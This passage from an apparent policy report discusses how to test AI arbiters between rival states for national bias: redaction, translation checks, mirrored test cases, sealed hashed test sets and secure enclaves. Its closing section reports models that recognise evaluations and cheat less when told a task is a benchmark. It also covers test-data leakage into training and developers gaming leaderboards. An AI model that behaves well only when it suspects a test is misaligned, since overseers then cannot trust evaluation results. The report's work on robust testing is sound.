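The labels achieve little if the rest of the file identifies the parties. Many readers would think of China and Taiwan if they read "Party D's fighters crossed the strait and turned back at the median line." A report on a lost aircraft may name a type that only one of the two air forces flies, and a complaint about data halls may mention a chip that only A's companies make. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026), which sets out a protocol for replacing names with codes, gives the commercial example that market value and sector together identify most of the very largest firms.

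Language models are good at this kind of inference. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), a model inferred users' countries from chat histories stripped of everything they had explicitly disclosed about themselves. It scored 0.86, where 1 is perfect and always guessing the most common country scores 0.26. For the median user, the first 5% of messages was enough to infer the country.

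The simplest way to measure leakage is to give the redacted file to a second model and ask which state is which. A and B's testers should give this model the names of the two states, because the broker will have them too. Random guesses would then be right about half the time. On 100 files, between 40 and 60 correct answers would be consistent with chance, while 90 would mean the redaction had failed. The testers could then paraphrase the text, remove the cues the second model relied on, and test again.

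Heavier redaction removes information that the broker needs. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, had GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and estimate the risk of a credit downgrade. Its estimates predicted real downgrades better when it read the original transcripts than when it read anonymised ones. The transcripts dated from after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised the outcomes. Context seems to explain the difference, since an announcement of 10,000 layoffs suggests trouble at a failing shop chain but may be good news at a profitable technology company. About 59% of the loss came from the model reading the same passage differently, and the rest from losing evidence or citing a different passage.

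In that study, numbers and the names of companies and people mattered more than places. This is awkward for A and B, because a figure such as 6 gigawatts is both useful evidence and a clue to the state's identity.

If a ruling changes after blinding, the redaction has removed either the bias or a relevant fact. Mirrored cases, in which the two states swap places, help to show which. Suppose the arbiter puts the chance that two halls are one site at 70% when B owns them and 50% when A does. If the redaction removed only the influence of the names, the blinded estimate should fall between those figures. An estimate of 35% would suggest that the redaction had removed something the ruling needed.

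### Running the case in both languages

Blinding hides the language of a filing only if someone translates it, and language alone can change a model's answer. A and B could have the whole file translated into both states' languages, run the case once in each and compare the rulings. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) put the same questions about the Aegean islands dispute to models in Turkish and in Greek.

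How much correction is needed for differences between languages depends on the model. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked eight models how they would vote on Swiss ballot questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, Claude on 93.8%, Llama on 58.3% and Mistral on 50.0%. Mistral supported 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused 42% of the Romansh questions. Choosing a consistent model may therefore work better than any method of reconciling an inconsistent model's answers.

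When the two rulings differ, it is better to compare their reasons than to split the difference. Splitting the difference works only if each language favours its own state by the same amount, which is often false. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek Chat's answers about Taiwan were much more biased in English than in Chinese. Comparing the reasons may show that the translators used a word for "site" that means a single building in one language and a whole campus in the other, or that one ruling overlooked a fact that the other used. The broker can correct such errors and run the case again. If the rulings still differ, the dispute should go to people whom both governments have appointed.

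The rule also has to cover evasive answers. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that 23% of Chinese models' political answers in Chinese neither complied nor openly refused, compared with 2% in English. If the broker treated an evasive answer as raising no objection, the English answer would win in nearly every such case.

Developers can also train a model to be more consistent across languages, but the gains so far are modest. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) raised the agreement between English and Chinese answers on a general exam from 68.9% to 72.3% for one model, and from 70.9% to 71.8% for another. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) compared training methods across 12 languages, and the gains from the method that improved consistency most did not carry over to free-form answers, which are what an arbiter writes. *Mitigating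 Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) also points out that consistency does not guarantee accuracy, since a model that gives the same wrong answer in every language is perfectly consistent. A model that favours A in both languages would likewise pass a test of consistency.

### A panel of models from different countries

If no single model is neutral, A and B might each nominate one, and the broker could combine their answers. But the combination can look almost perfectly neutral when neither model is. In Bladon and Bent's scores, Qwen's overall lean towards China was +2.91 and Mistral's was −2.77, so their average is +0.07.

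Qwen's lean toward China, measured in log-odds, varied by subject, from +0.54 in disputes over technology exports to +4.95 in disputes over sovereignty. If Mistral's lean stayed at −2.77 throughout, a panel that weighted the two models equally would average (0.54 − 2.77)/2 = −1.12 on technology and (4.95 − 2.77)/2 = +1.09 on sovereignty, or odds of about 3 to 1 against China on technology and 3 to 1 for it on sovereignty. No fixed weighting would cancel the leans on both subjects, because Qwen would need 84% of the weight on technology but only 36% on sovereignty.

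The balance also depends on the answer format. When the models explained their reasoning before choosing, Qwen's lean fell to +0.84 and Mistral's grew to −3.27. The panel's average was then −1.2, a clear lean against China. Two opposite leans average to neutral only if they are equal in size on the topic in question and in the format the broker uses.

A bigger problem is a lean that all the panel's members share. Each member's lean is the sum of *c*, which is common to the panel, and *d*ᵢ, which is the member's own. Averaging many members can cancel the *d*ᵢ but leaves *c* unchanged. Three models that lean towards A by 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 still lean towards A by 1.0 on average.

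There is good evidence that models from different countries share leans. In *PowerBench*, American and Chinese models leaned the same way between the United States and China in every type of request. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) found that DeepSeek's models were as culturally close to the United States as American models. Even GigaChat, the Russian model, usually favored the American account of disputes with China. Overlapping training text is a likely cause, though these studies do not establish it. A panel could also contain closely related models, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and R1 1776, an American company's retrained version of it.

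Voting creates a different problem, because if A's model sides with A and B's with B, a panel of two deadlocks on the cases that matter. A third model would break the tie, but it would then decide every contested case, so choosing it amounts to choosing the arbiter. A and B could instead accept only unanimous rulings and send everything else to people. This makes a panel a good way to find doubtful cases, but running several models costs more, and more systems hold both states' secrets. Referring cases to people also helps whichever state prefers delay, so the treaty should specify what happens to the data halls in the meantime.

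### Training on mirrored cases

A developer can try to change the model itself by training it on mirrored cases. Let *x* be a case and σ*x* its mirror image. Let *s* be the probability of a violation that the model reports, and let *q* measure how well each ruling matches the answer that both governments accept. A possible reward is

*q*(*x*) + *q*(σ*x*) − λ|*s*(*x*) − *s*(σ*x*)|,

where λ sets the penalty for treating the two versions differently. The *q* terms are essential. Without them, a model could earn the highest reward by answering "50%" to everything.

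The nearest published work concerns American politics. In training, Anthropic rewards Claude for answers that fit a written list of traits. One trait is that readers should not be able to tell whether Claude is conservative or liberal. To test the result, the company wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair taking opposing political perspectives, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful.

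Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's grader placed two competitors above Anthropic's own models, which is reassuring. But the scores do not show how much the training helped, because Anthropic did not publish results from before and after it. Some models also ran with standing instructions and others without.

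The choice of grader mattered most for Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes graded a pair as even-handed when one answer looked helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. If A and B used such a grader to train a broker, they might teach it to politely evade one side's requests.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles each. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults, including one-sided coverage and amplifying the user's slant. On a scale where 0 means no bias, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored up to 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The improvement could have come from any of the changes between these models. Emotionally charged liberal questions biased the answers more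 than charged conservative ones did. A broker might similarly be swayed more by one government's anger than by the other's.

A and B can learn little about national bias from either company's test. OpenAI began its testing with American English, and Anthropic states that it did not assess international politics. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also among the models that rated the same policy lower when China or Russia sponsored it. Training on mirrored cases about states may well correct this bias, but the developer would have to show that the correction holds for countries and types of dispute outside the training set.

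### Removing an official position

Attempts to retrain DeepSeek-R1 are closer to the problem of bias between states. Perplexity, an American AI search company, trained R1 further to remove Chinese government censorship and released the result as R1 1776. The company's own description, *R1 1776*, reports tests on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, which measured how often the model evaded a question or sanitised its answer. It also reports that the model was as good at mathematics and reasoning as before.

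Outside testers found the correction incomplete. China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) reports that R1 1776 handled most disputed topics with more nuance in English, but that its answers in Chinese had barely changed. Asked about Taiwan in Chinese, it still said the island had been part of China "since ancient times". These tests were informal and covered only a few questions. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that a compressed version of a smaller R1 1776 model again refused to discuss some topics, in line with official Chinese positions. Developers routinely compress models to make them cheaper to run, and doing so may undo a correction.

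Retraining can also replace one government's limits with another's. China Media Project's *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit* (2025) describes a version of DeepSeek that the Indian company Ola appeared to have adapted. This version answered questions about China that the original refused, but refused questions critical of Narendra Modi's government. In *Refusal Steering* (2025), García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus removed a Chinese model's political refusals with a technique that can also introduce new ones.

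Perplexity's tests cannot show whether it removed a bias or replaced it with another, because a model that stops evading questions about Taiwan might adopt Washington's account instead. Comparing the model with other models does not settle this either. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 deviated from other models on sensitive Chinese topics, but notes that most of those models were Western and that a different comparison group could give different results. A and B would need mirrored cases, plus questions that each government chose because it expected the other's allies to get them wrong. If a retrained model improved on B's questions and got worse on A's, the retraining would have shifted the bias rather than removed it.

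### Principles that both governments write

Companies have written all of these neutrality rules themselves. A and B could negotiate their own, which would take longer but would let each government object before training began. Specific rules would help much more than vague principles, since both governments could sign "use neutral terms" and then disagree about every term. The rules could state which name to use for a disputed region, what counts as one site, and how much evidence a finding of violation requires.

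OpenAI turned its written standards into instructions for a grader, with a model answer for each question, which suggests a way to make such principles precise. A and B could each write 50 sample cases, and lawyers from both governments could separately grade the same draft rulings on them. Wherever the grades differ, the principle is still ambiguous and the negotiators have to rewrite it. The developer would train only after that, using the agreed cases but keeping some back for testing.

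The easier version puts the finished principles in the prompt, although the model may then follow them only partly. Training the model on them should have a stronger effect, but both governments would have to trust the developer or watch the work. Neither version protects anyone who had no say in the principles. For example, A and B might agree that the broker should never mention either government's surveillance of its citizens, and the five smaller states could object that the two largest parties had written the rules to suit themselves.

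### Matching the remedy to the source

The tests that reveal a bias often give clues to where it comes from, and the choice of remedy should start there.

| What the tests show | Likely source | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The lean disappears when the names do | Associations with the states | Blinding, with a leakage check |
| The lean appears in only one language | Training text or translation | Better translation, or a more consistent model |
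| The raw model is even but the finished one leans | Post-training | Retraining from the raw model |
| The raw model leans too | Training text | Another model, or retraining on mirrored cases |
| The online service refuses but the downloaded model answers | The company's filter | Running the model on the parties' own machines |
| Mirrored cases match but one state keeps losing | The rule or the evidence | Renegotiating the rule or improving the evidence |

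For an arbiter, A and B should probably choose the most even-handed model they can find, hide from it which state is which, run each case in both languages, and refer cases to people when the two results disagree. These steps need no access to the model's training, and both governments can inspect the results. It is harder to hide the parties' identities from a mediator, so a mediator depends more on agreed principles and retraining. If a verifier makes more mistakes about B's data halls because its training included few like them, it needs more examples from B, and instructing it to be fair will not help.

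Remedies can interfere with one another. If an instruction was added to offset a bias towards state A, and retraining later removes that bias, the instruction may push the broker towards state B. The governments should therefore add one remedy at a time and repeat the tests after each, on the exact version of the model they will use as the broker.

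## Designing tests that each side can run

Suppose one of A's companies retrains the arbiter and reports that it no longer leans towards A. If the company wrote, ran and scored the tests itself, B must take its rival's word for it. An acceptance test is a test, with a pass mark agreed beforehand, that the broker must pass before the parties rely on it. Each government will trust such a test only if the other government could not have rigged it, so both must take part in every stage. Researchers, regulators and companies have tried most parts of the seven-step procedure below, but apparently no two states have tried the whole procedure.

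### Step 1: Agree on the definition and the pass mark

Each side can test the arbiter on disputes like the one over the two halls, in which the owner wins if the arbiter counts two sites. Each pair of cases presents the same dispute twice, with A as the owner in one version and B in the other. The pair scores +1 if the owner wins only when it is A, −1 if the owner wins only when it is B, and 0 if the owner wins both times or loses both times. The lean, *L*, is the average score. If 12% of pairs favour A and 8% favour B, *L* is 4 percentage points.

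"No statistically significant difference" is a bad pass mark, because a small test will rarely find a significant difference even if the arbiter leans towards one side. A company could therefore help its arbiter pass by keeping the test short. A difference is significant if an arbiter with no lean would be unlikely to produce one that large by chance. Suppose A and B run 50 pairs and the verdict changes in ten, seven times in A's favour and three times in B's. Ten tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about a third of the time, so the gap of 8 points is not significant. But the data are also compatible with a lean towards A of about 18 points.

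Two tests that find no significant lean don't establish that the broker is impartial. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) point out in *Replication of null results* that an original study and its repeat can both find nothing significant because both were too small. In a very large test of 20,000 pairs, by contrast, even a 1-point lean would be statistically significant, though few governments would care about it. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, found detectable differences between the languages in four models, but none was larger than 4.8 points, within the benchmark's margin of 10.

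Equivalence testing is a better basis for the pass mark. As Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains, it comes from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. No test can show that a lean is exactly zero, but a test can rule out any lean large enough to matter. The parties first choose a margin, *m*. The arbiter then counts as biased until the data rule out a lean of *m* or more in either direction. In practice, the testers calculate a 90% confidence interval,

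*L* ± 1.645 √(*p*/*n*),

where *n* is the number of pairs and *p* is the share whose verdict changes. The arbiter passes if the whole interval lies between −*m* and +*m*.

The main alternative is a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit "no lean" and "some lean". *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) recommends it for testing whether an effect is absent altogether. But A and B would first have to agree on how large any lean was likely to be, which they could also dispute.

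The margin is a political choice. If each state is the owner equally often, a lean of 5 points moves about one ruling in 40 to the favoured side. The governments also need a rule for unclear results. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) proposes three verdicts for audits of insurers: pass if the interval is entirely inside the margin, fail if it is entirely outside, and "insufficient information" otherwise. Without the third verdict, the state that liked the arbiter would call an unclear result a pass and its rival would call it a failure.

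### How many cases the test needs

Suppose the margin is 5 points, 20% of pairs change verdict, and the arbiter has no true lean, so the changes go equally often each way. The number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of passing is

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² *p*/*m*² = 8.56 × 0.20/0.05² ≈ 690.

With the 1.645, an arbiter whose true lean is at the margin has at most a 5% chance of passing. With the 1.282, a fair arbiter has a 10% chance of failing for looking too favourable to A and another 10% for looking too favourable to B. With 690 pairs, the interval extends 2.8 points either side of *L*. If 76 pairs favoured A and 62 favoured B, *L* would be 2.0 points, the interval would run from −0.8 to 4.8, and the arbiter would just pass.

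*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives a similar formula with 0.842 in place of 1.282, which reduces the requirement to 495 pairs. Lakens's version is safer because Singh's doesn't account for the fact that a fair arbiter can fail on either side, and such an arbiter's actual chance of passing would be only about 60%.

| Change to the example | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| None | 690 |
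| Only 5% of pairs change verdict | 170 |
| The margin is 2.5 points | 2,740 |
| The arbiter has a true lean of 2 points | 1,370 |
| A fair arbiter should pass 90% of the time | 870 |

The last row matters if the arbiter has to pass both A's set and B's. A fair arbiter would pass both only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) with 690 pairs in each set, but 81% of the time with 870.

For a verifier, the testers compare false alarm rates, using cases known to be compliant. Suppose the verifier wrongly flags 2% of A's and 4% of B's. The number of cases per state that gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference is

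*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² [*p*_A(1 − *p*_A) + *p*_B(1 − *p*_B)]/(*p*_A − *p*_B)² = 7.85 × 0.058/0.02² ≈ 1,140.

This test is designed to detect a difference, so finding none would not count as a pass. If both states' true false-alarm rates are 2%, showing that they are within 1 percentage point of each other takes about 3,360 compliant cases per state. Miss rates need separate cases, and distinguishing a 10% miss rate from a 20% one takes about 200 planted violations per state.

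A perfect score can also mislead, because a verifier whose actual false alarm rate is *q* has a (1 − *q*)ⁿ chance of raising none in *n* cases. Setting this chance to 5% gives *q* ≈ 3/*n*, a shortcut that *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for drug trials in which nobody had a bad reaction. A verifier with no false alarms in 300 cases could therefore have an actual rate near 1%. On the 9,950 compliant records from B in the earlier example, that would be about 100 false accusations.

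### Step 2: Let each side write mirrored cases

Each government writes its own set of test cases, because each knows best where it expects unfair treatment. A neutral body could write all the cases instead. That would be cheaper and the cases would be more uniform, but A and B would have to find a body they both trusted, and it might miss the subjects that worry them.

A state can't easily slant a properly mirrored case. If B writes a dispute in which the owner is obviously right, the owner should win in both versions and the pair scores zero. To slant the result, B would have to include a detail that fits only one of the two states. *Poli-Bias* guards against this by changing only the country names. It keeps the same generic places, such as "Eastville", in both versions and sets every scenario in the future so that it can't match a real event.

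Many pairs from one template provide less information than the same number of pairs from separate disputes, because a quirk in the template affects them all. If each template produces *k* pairs whose scores have a correlation of ρ, the test needs 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ times as many pairs as it would if they were independent. With ten pairs per template and a correlation of 0.1, the number needed rises from 690 to about 1,310.

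Some verdicts will change for reasons unrelated to the names. *Poli-Bias* therefore also reworded the opening sentence of its prompts without swapping the countries. Rewording alone produced substantial inconsistency, and swapping the countries added 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 15. A and B should also include reworded versions to learn how much of the 20% is noise.

### Step 3: Have both sides check the translations

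If the arbiter will work in two languages, each pair needs a version in both. A small difference in wording, as with the word for "site", could look like bias. To measure this, *Lost in Translation* (2026) compares each translated test item with its English original, then translates the English into German, Finnish or Japanese and back. This changes the wording but not the language, so any resulting change in the score is noise.

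Checking translations conflicts with keeping the cases secret, because B's translators can't check A's cases without reading them. Translators from both states could work in isolation until the test is over, as people who set national exams do in some countries, but one leak would spoil the set. The states could instead check the translations after opening the sets but before anyone sees the arbiter's answers. This is more secure, and the translators can't strike out a pair because they dislike the result. But a badly translated set might lose so many pairs that the test becomes too small. For rival states, this risk is probably better than the risk of a leak, and each state can reduce it by writing some spare pairs.

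### Step 4: Seal each set before fixing the model

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the file. Each state publishes the hash of its file of test cases and keeps the file secret. When the state later opens the file, its rival recalculates the hash and checks that it matches the published one. Each file should include a long random string, or the rival could hash likely cases and look for a match.

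Each side could bias the test if it saw the other's work too early. If B could study the finished model before sealing its test set, it could try thousands of disputes and keep those in which the arbiter happened to favour A. If A's company could read B's set before finishing the model, it could train the arbiter on those cases. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, calls this "teach to the test". Test data can also leak into training by accident. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in the training of roughly half of 31 models.

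The alternative is to publish the cases. Outside experts could then find mistakes in them, and neither government could accuse the other of writing trick questions. But the developer could also prepare for published cases, and the scores would soon reflect that preparation rather than the broker's impartiality. A and B could publish 100 sample pairs to show the style of the test and keep the rest sealed.

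A hash proves that a set has not changed, but not that nobody leaked it. To limit the damage from a leak, each state could seal several thousand pairs, hash each one separately and choose at random which to use. Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest the same order for inspecting AI use in data centres in *Verification for International AI Governance*, with the operator committing to its records before the inspector picks a random sample to check. To choose the pairs, each state could seal a secret number along with them. After the model is fixed, both states reveal their numbers, and the sum determines the sample, so neither can steer the choice alone.

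### Step 5: Run both sets on the same frozen model

A new sentence in the prompt can change whose side a model takes, so A and B need to fix more than the weights. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that publishes its approved versions of the model, the software that runs the model and the standing instructions. A and B should hash all three, along with the settings that control randomness and any documents the arbiter can look up. The operator should run A's and B's test cases in one shuffled batch, so that nobody can treat one side's cases differently from the other's.

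If the model runs on A's machines, B will want to know that A didn't alter the answers. Harack and colleagues note that a second machine running the same model with the same random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices) should be able to reproduce an answer exactly, though this takes careful engineering. B could then check A's answers by rerunning a random sample of the cases on hardware it trusts.

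A cheaper alternative is to send the cases through the company's online service, but the company would then see every case and could update the model partway through the test. Huang and Hooker recommend sending all requests within a short period and recording the model version each time. That may be adequate for auditing an insurer, but it requires too much trust in a company that belongs to a rival state.

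### Step 6: Open the sets and score them by a fixed rule

A test's result can depend more on the scoring rule than on the model. Singh found that one model's reported accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6% when a different program extracted the final answers from the same output. A and B should therefore seal the scoring program along with the cases. If the arbiter rules on one version of a pair but refuses to rule on the other, the program should count that as a changed verdict.

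A simple program can score a ruling of "one site" or "two sites", but it can't detect whether the written reasons were harsher on one state or left out a fact that helped it. Human reviewers can, though reading the 1,380 rulings in a set of 690 pairs would take one person 230 hours at ten minutes each. Reviewers who know which state wrote a set may also mark it strategically.

Another language model could do this work quickly, but it may also be biased. In *Jury Duty* (2026), AI judges rated images that American and Chinese people had also rated. On the Chinese images, the judges' average error was 1.83 measured against the American ratings and 0.94 against the Chinese ones. Leniency could explain this gap without any preference for the Chinese view, because the judges almost never gave the lowest marks and the Chinese raters were more lenient than the American ones. A and B might likewise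 mistake a judging model's leniency for bias toward one side.

*Poli-Bias* used Claude Opus 4.5 to judge pairs of answers and checked its judgments in four ways. Claude scored each pair in both orders. GLM-4.7, a model from a Chinese company, scored the pairs again. Both judges rescored a subset with the country names hidden, and two people scored 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores. The two judges ranked the tested models consistently, hiding the names made little difference, and the people agreed reasonably well with Claude. A and B could copy this by each nominating a judging model, hiding the country names from both, and sending the answers on which the models disagree, with a random sample of the rest, to a joint panel of people.

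The rule should also cover more than the average because, as with deference to the asker, changes in opposite directions can cancel out. In Singh's example from mathematics, two compressed versions of the same model differed by only 0.58 points in accuracy, but on 17.7% of the problems one was right and the other wrong. *PowerBench* reports both a signed bias, in which opposite effects cancel, and an unsigned one, in which they don't. A and B could also limit the share of pairs that change, after allowing for the changes that rewording alone produces.

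### When A's set shows bias and B's does not

The two governments' test sets may give different results by chance. Suppose each set has 690 pairs. A's set shows a lean towards B of 4 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 6.8, and B's set shows a lean of 1 point in the same direction, with an interval from −1.8 to 3.8. Under the three-verdict rule, A's result is "insufficient information" and B's is a pass. But the gap between the two results is 3 points, with an interval from about −1 to 7. That interval includes zero, so both sets may be measuring the same lean. Combining the sets gives a lean of 2.5 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 4.5, which is a pass. The treaty could allow the sets to be combined if the governments agreed to this before seeing any scores.

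If A's set instead showed a lean of 9 points, it would be unlikely to be due to chance, and combining the sets would hide it. A joint panel should then read A's pairs without seeing the arbiter's answers and remove any whose two versions are not equivalent. If the lean remains, the sets probably cover different subjects; perhaps A wrote mostly about sovereignty and B mostly about data halls. Each state can test this by writing new cases on the other's subject. If the lean recurs on sovereignty but not on data halls, the governments could use the arbiter for data halls only.

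Requiring the arbiter to pass both sets gives each state a veto, and a state might write bad cases to use it. This matters little before the treaty is in force, because either state can refuse to sign anyway. Afterwards, a state that expected to lose a ruling could try to sabotage the next test. The treaty should therefore require that when a new version of the arbiter fails, the last version that passed stays in service, unless the test also reveals a fault in that older version.

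### Step 7: Retest after every update

An update can change many rulings without changing the overall score. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. In 145 of them, the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different problems right. "Update" should therefore include compression, prompt changes and further training.

Retesting gives the developer more chances to pass by luck. An arbiter whose true lean is exactly at the margin has about a 5% chance of passing each test, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. Trask and colleagues cite a leading AI company that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the one that scored highest. A and B should limit the number of attempts and record every one.

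Retesting also uses up cases, since a set is no longer secret once it has been opened. At 870 pairs per test, four updates a year for five years would take 17,400 pairs from each state. The governments could retest only after major updates, but the developer would then have a reason to call every update minor. Huang and Hooker suggest continuous monitoring, with a threshold that triggers a new audit. This would help, but it would detect a lean only after it had affected real rulings. Allowing one update a year, apart from urgent security fixes, would be simpler and would need only 4,350 pairs from each state.

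### Testing on data that a state cannot show

B may want to test the verifier on a military data centre's real power logs, which it will never show to A or A's companies. The simplest solution is for the developer to publish the weights so that B can run the test on its own machines, but this also lets each government practise deceiving the verifier in private. If the weights are secret, the developer has to hide them from B while B hides its logs from the developer.

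A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its memory, so the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software it is running, so both sides can check that it is the software they approved. In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tested an enclave with the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the AI company Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the method. Each side supplied a model or dataset to protect and an invented stand-in with the same format. A researcher used the stand-ins to write the test code. Both sides read and approved the code, the enclave ran it on the protected versions, and only the researcher received the result. The enclave then shut down and erased what it held.

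The 2024 test took 28 minutes in all, but moving the files and running the code took only about one. The rest was spent reaching agreement, even with everyone on the same call. The test suggests that two organisations can inspect the same code and jointly control its use. But Harack overstates what happened in saying that the code ran on "private data from multiple organizations". The "protected" model was GPT-2, an old public model, and the dataset was five rows from a public collection. The researcher could also see the model's full design. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the test did not protect anyone's real secrets.

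*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports a 2026 test in which outside evaluators ran secret prompts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights, and Google did not see the prompts. In the planned method, a party may hide parts of its code if software confirms that those parts use only approved operations that can't send data out. *Double Blind Evals* acknowledges that this was too hard to do fully for Gemini, so the evaluators accepted some Google code that nobody outside had inspected. The test also ran on Google's cloud, and Google's own services signed and checked the proof of what the secure enclave used for the test was running.

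That was a reasonable compromise between a company and its evaluators, but B could hardly accept it from A. SecurityWeek reports that researchers have broken this kind of protection with a device attached to a machine's memory, and that Intel and AMD do not promise to stop attackers with physical access. A state hosting the enclave would have that access. Harack doubts that present enclaves would withstand a determined great power, and suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes purpose-built hardware that would reveal only the final result to either side.

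Even with a perfect enclave, if B announces that the verifier failed on B's secret logs, A can't tell whether the logs were genuine and honestly labelled. B could publish a hash of each day's logs as it records them. This would prove that B hadn't changed the logs later, but not that they were true to begin with. Private tests are therefore most useful for helping B decide whether to trust the verifier. To convince A of a result, B needs cases that A can eventually read.

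## What a passed test does and does not prove

Suppose one of A's companies built the arbiter, both governments have opened their sealed test sets, and the arbiter has passed. B's ministers must now decide whether to let it rule on their data halls. The pass is good evidence that this version, on cases like those in the sets, favours either state by less than the 5-point margin. B needs broader assurance that whatever is running on the day of a crisis will treat B fairly in a dispute that nobody wrote a test for.

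### A lean on one topic in 200

Suppose the treaty could lead to disputes on 200 topics and the arbiter is fair on 199 of them. On the other, the seizure of chip shipments at sea, it favours A whatever the facts. If 690 mirrored pairs cover the topics evenly, three or four concern seizures. If all of them favour A, they add only 3.45/690, or 0.5 points, to the average lean. The interval would run from about −2.3 to 3.3 points, so the arbiter would pass comfortably. A bigger test of the same kind would be more misleading, because the average would stay near 0.5 points and the interval around it would shrink, letting the arbiter pass by a wider margin.

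Scoring each topic separately works better. With five pairs on each of 200 topics, or 1,000 pairs in all, the testers could flag any topic on which at least four of the five pairs favour the same state. If 20% of verdicts change at random, equally often each way, this rule wrongly flags about one topic in every five tests. It always flags a topic on which A always wins, but if 60% of the pairs on a topic favour A and none favour B, it flags that topic only about a third of the time.

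This assumes that somebody put seizures on the list. A crisis may differ from the test in other ways, such as involving forged evidence or requiring a ruling within the hour. B could ask people who didn't help write the test sets to invent such crises. A more reliable remedy is to let the arbiter rule only on topics on which it has passed the test and send everything else to people, although that leaves the most dangerous disputes without an AI arbiter.

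### A model that suspects a test

A pass also means less if the arbiter behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in one of the institute's pre-release tests, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

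In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 somewhat older models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time. In each company's family of closed models, the newest was best at this. Mirrored cases may be particularly easy to recognize as tests, because real disputes seldom come with invented facts and two tidy accounts.

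A small calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose B starts with a 30% suspicion that the arbiter leans badly towards A. A fair arbiter passes 80% of the time and a biased one 5%. After a pass, B's suspicion should fall to

(0.3 × 0.05)/(0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 2.6%.

Now suppose a biased arbiter has a 50% chance of recognising the test and, if it does, rules fairly until the test ends. Its chance of passing rises to 42.5%, and a pass lowers B's suspicion only from 30% to 19%. If the arbiter always recognised the test and ruled fairly throughout, a pass would provide no evidence of impartiality and B's suspicion would stay at 30%.

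The 96% figure can't go straight into this formula, because a model may consider that a case is a test without ruling differently as a result. The evidence on whether models act on such suspicions is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said that they were being tested. But peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line telling them that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

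Anthropic inspected Mythos 5.2's internal activity and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour. B would need to know how it changes national lean in particular, and none of these studies measured that.

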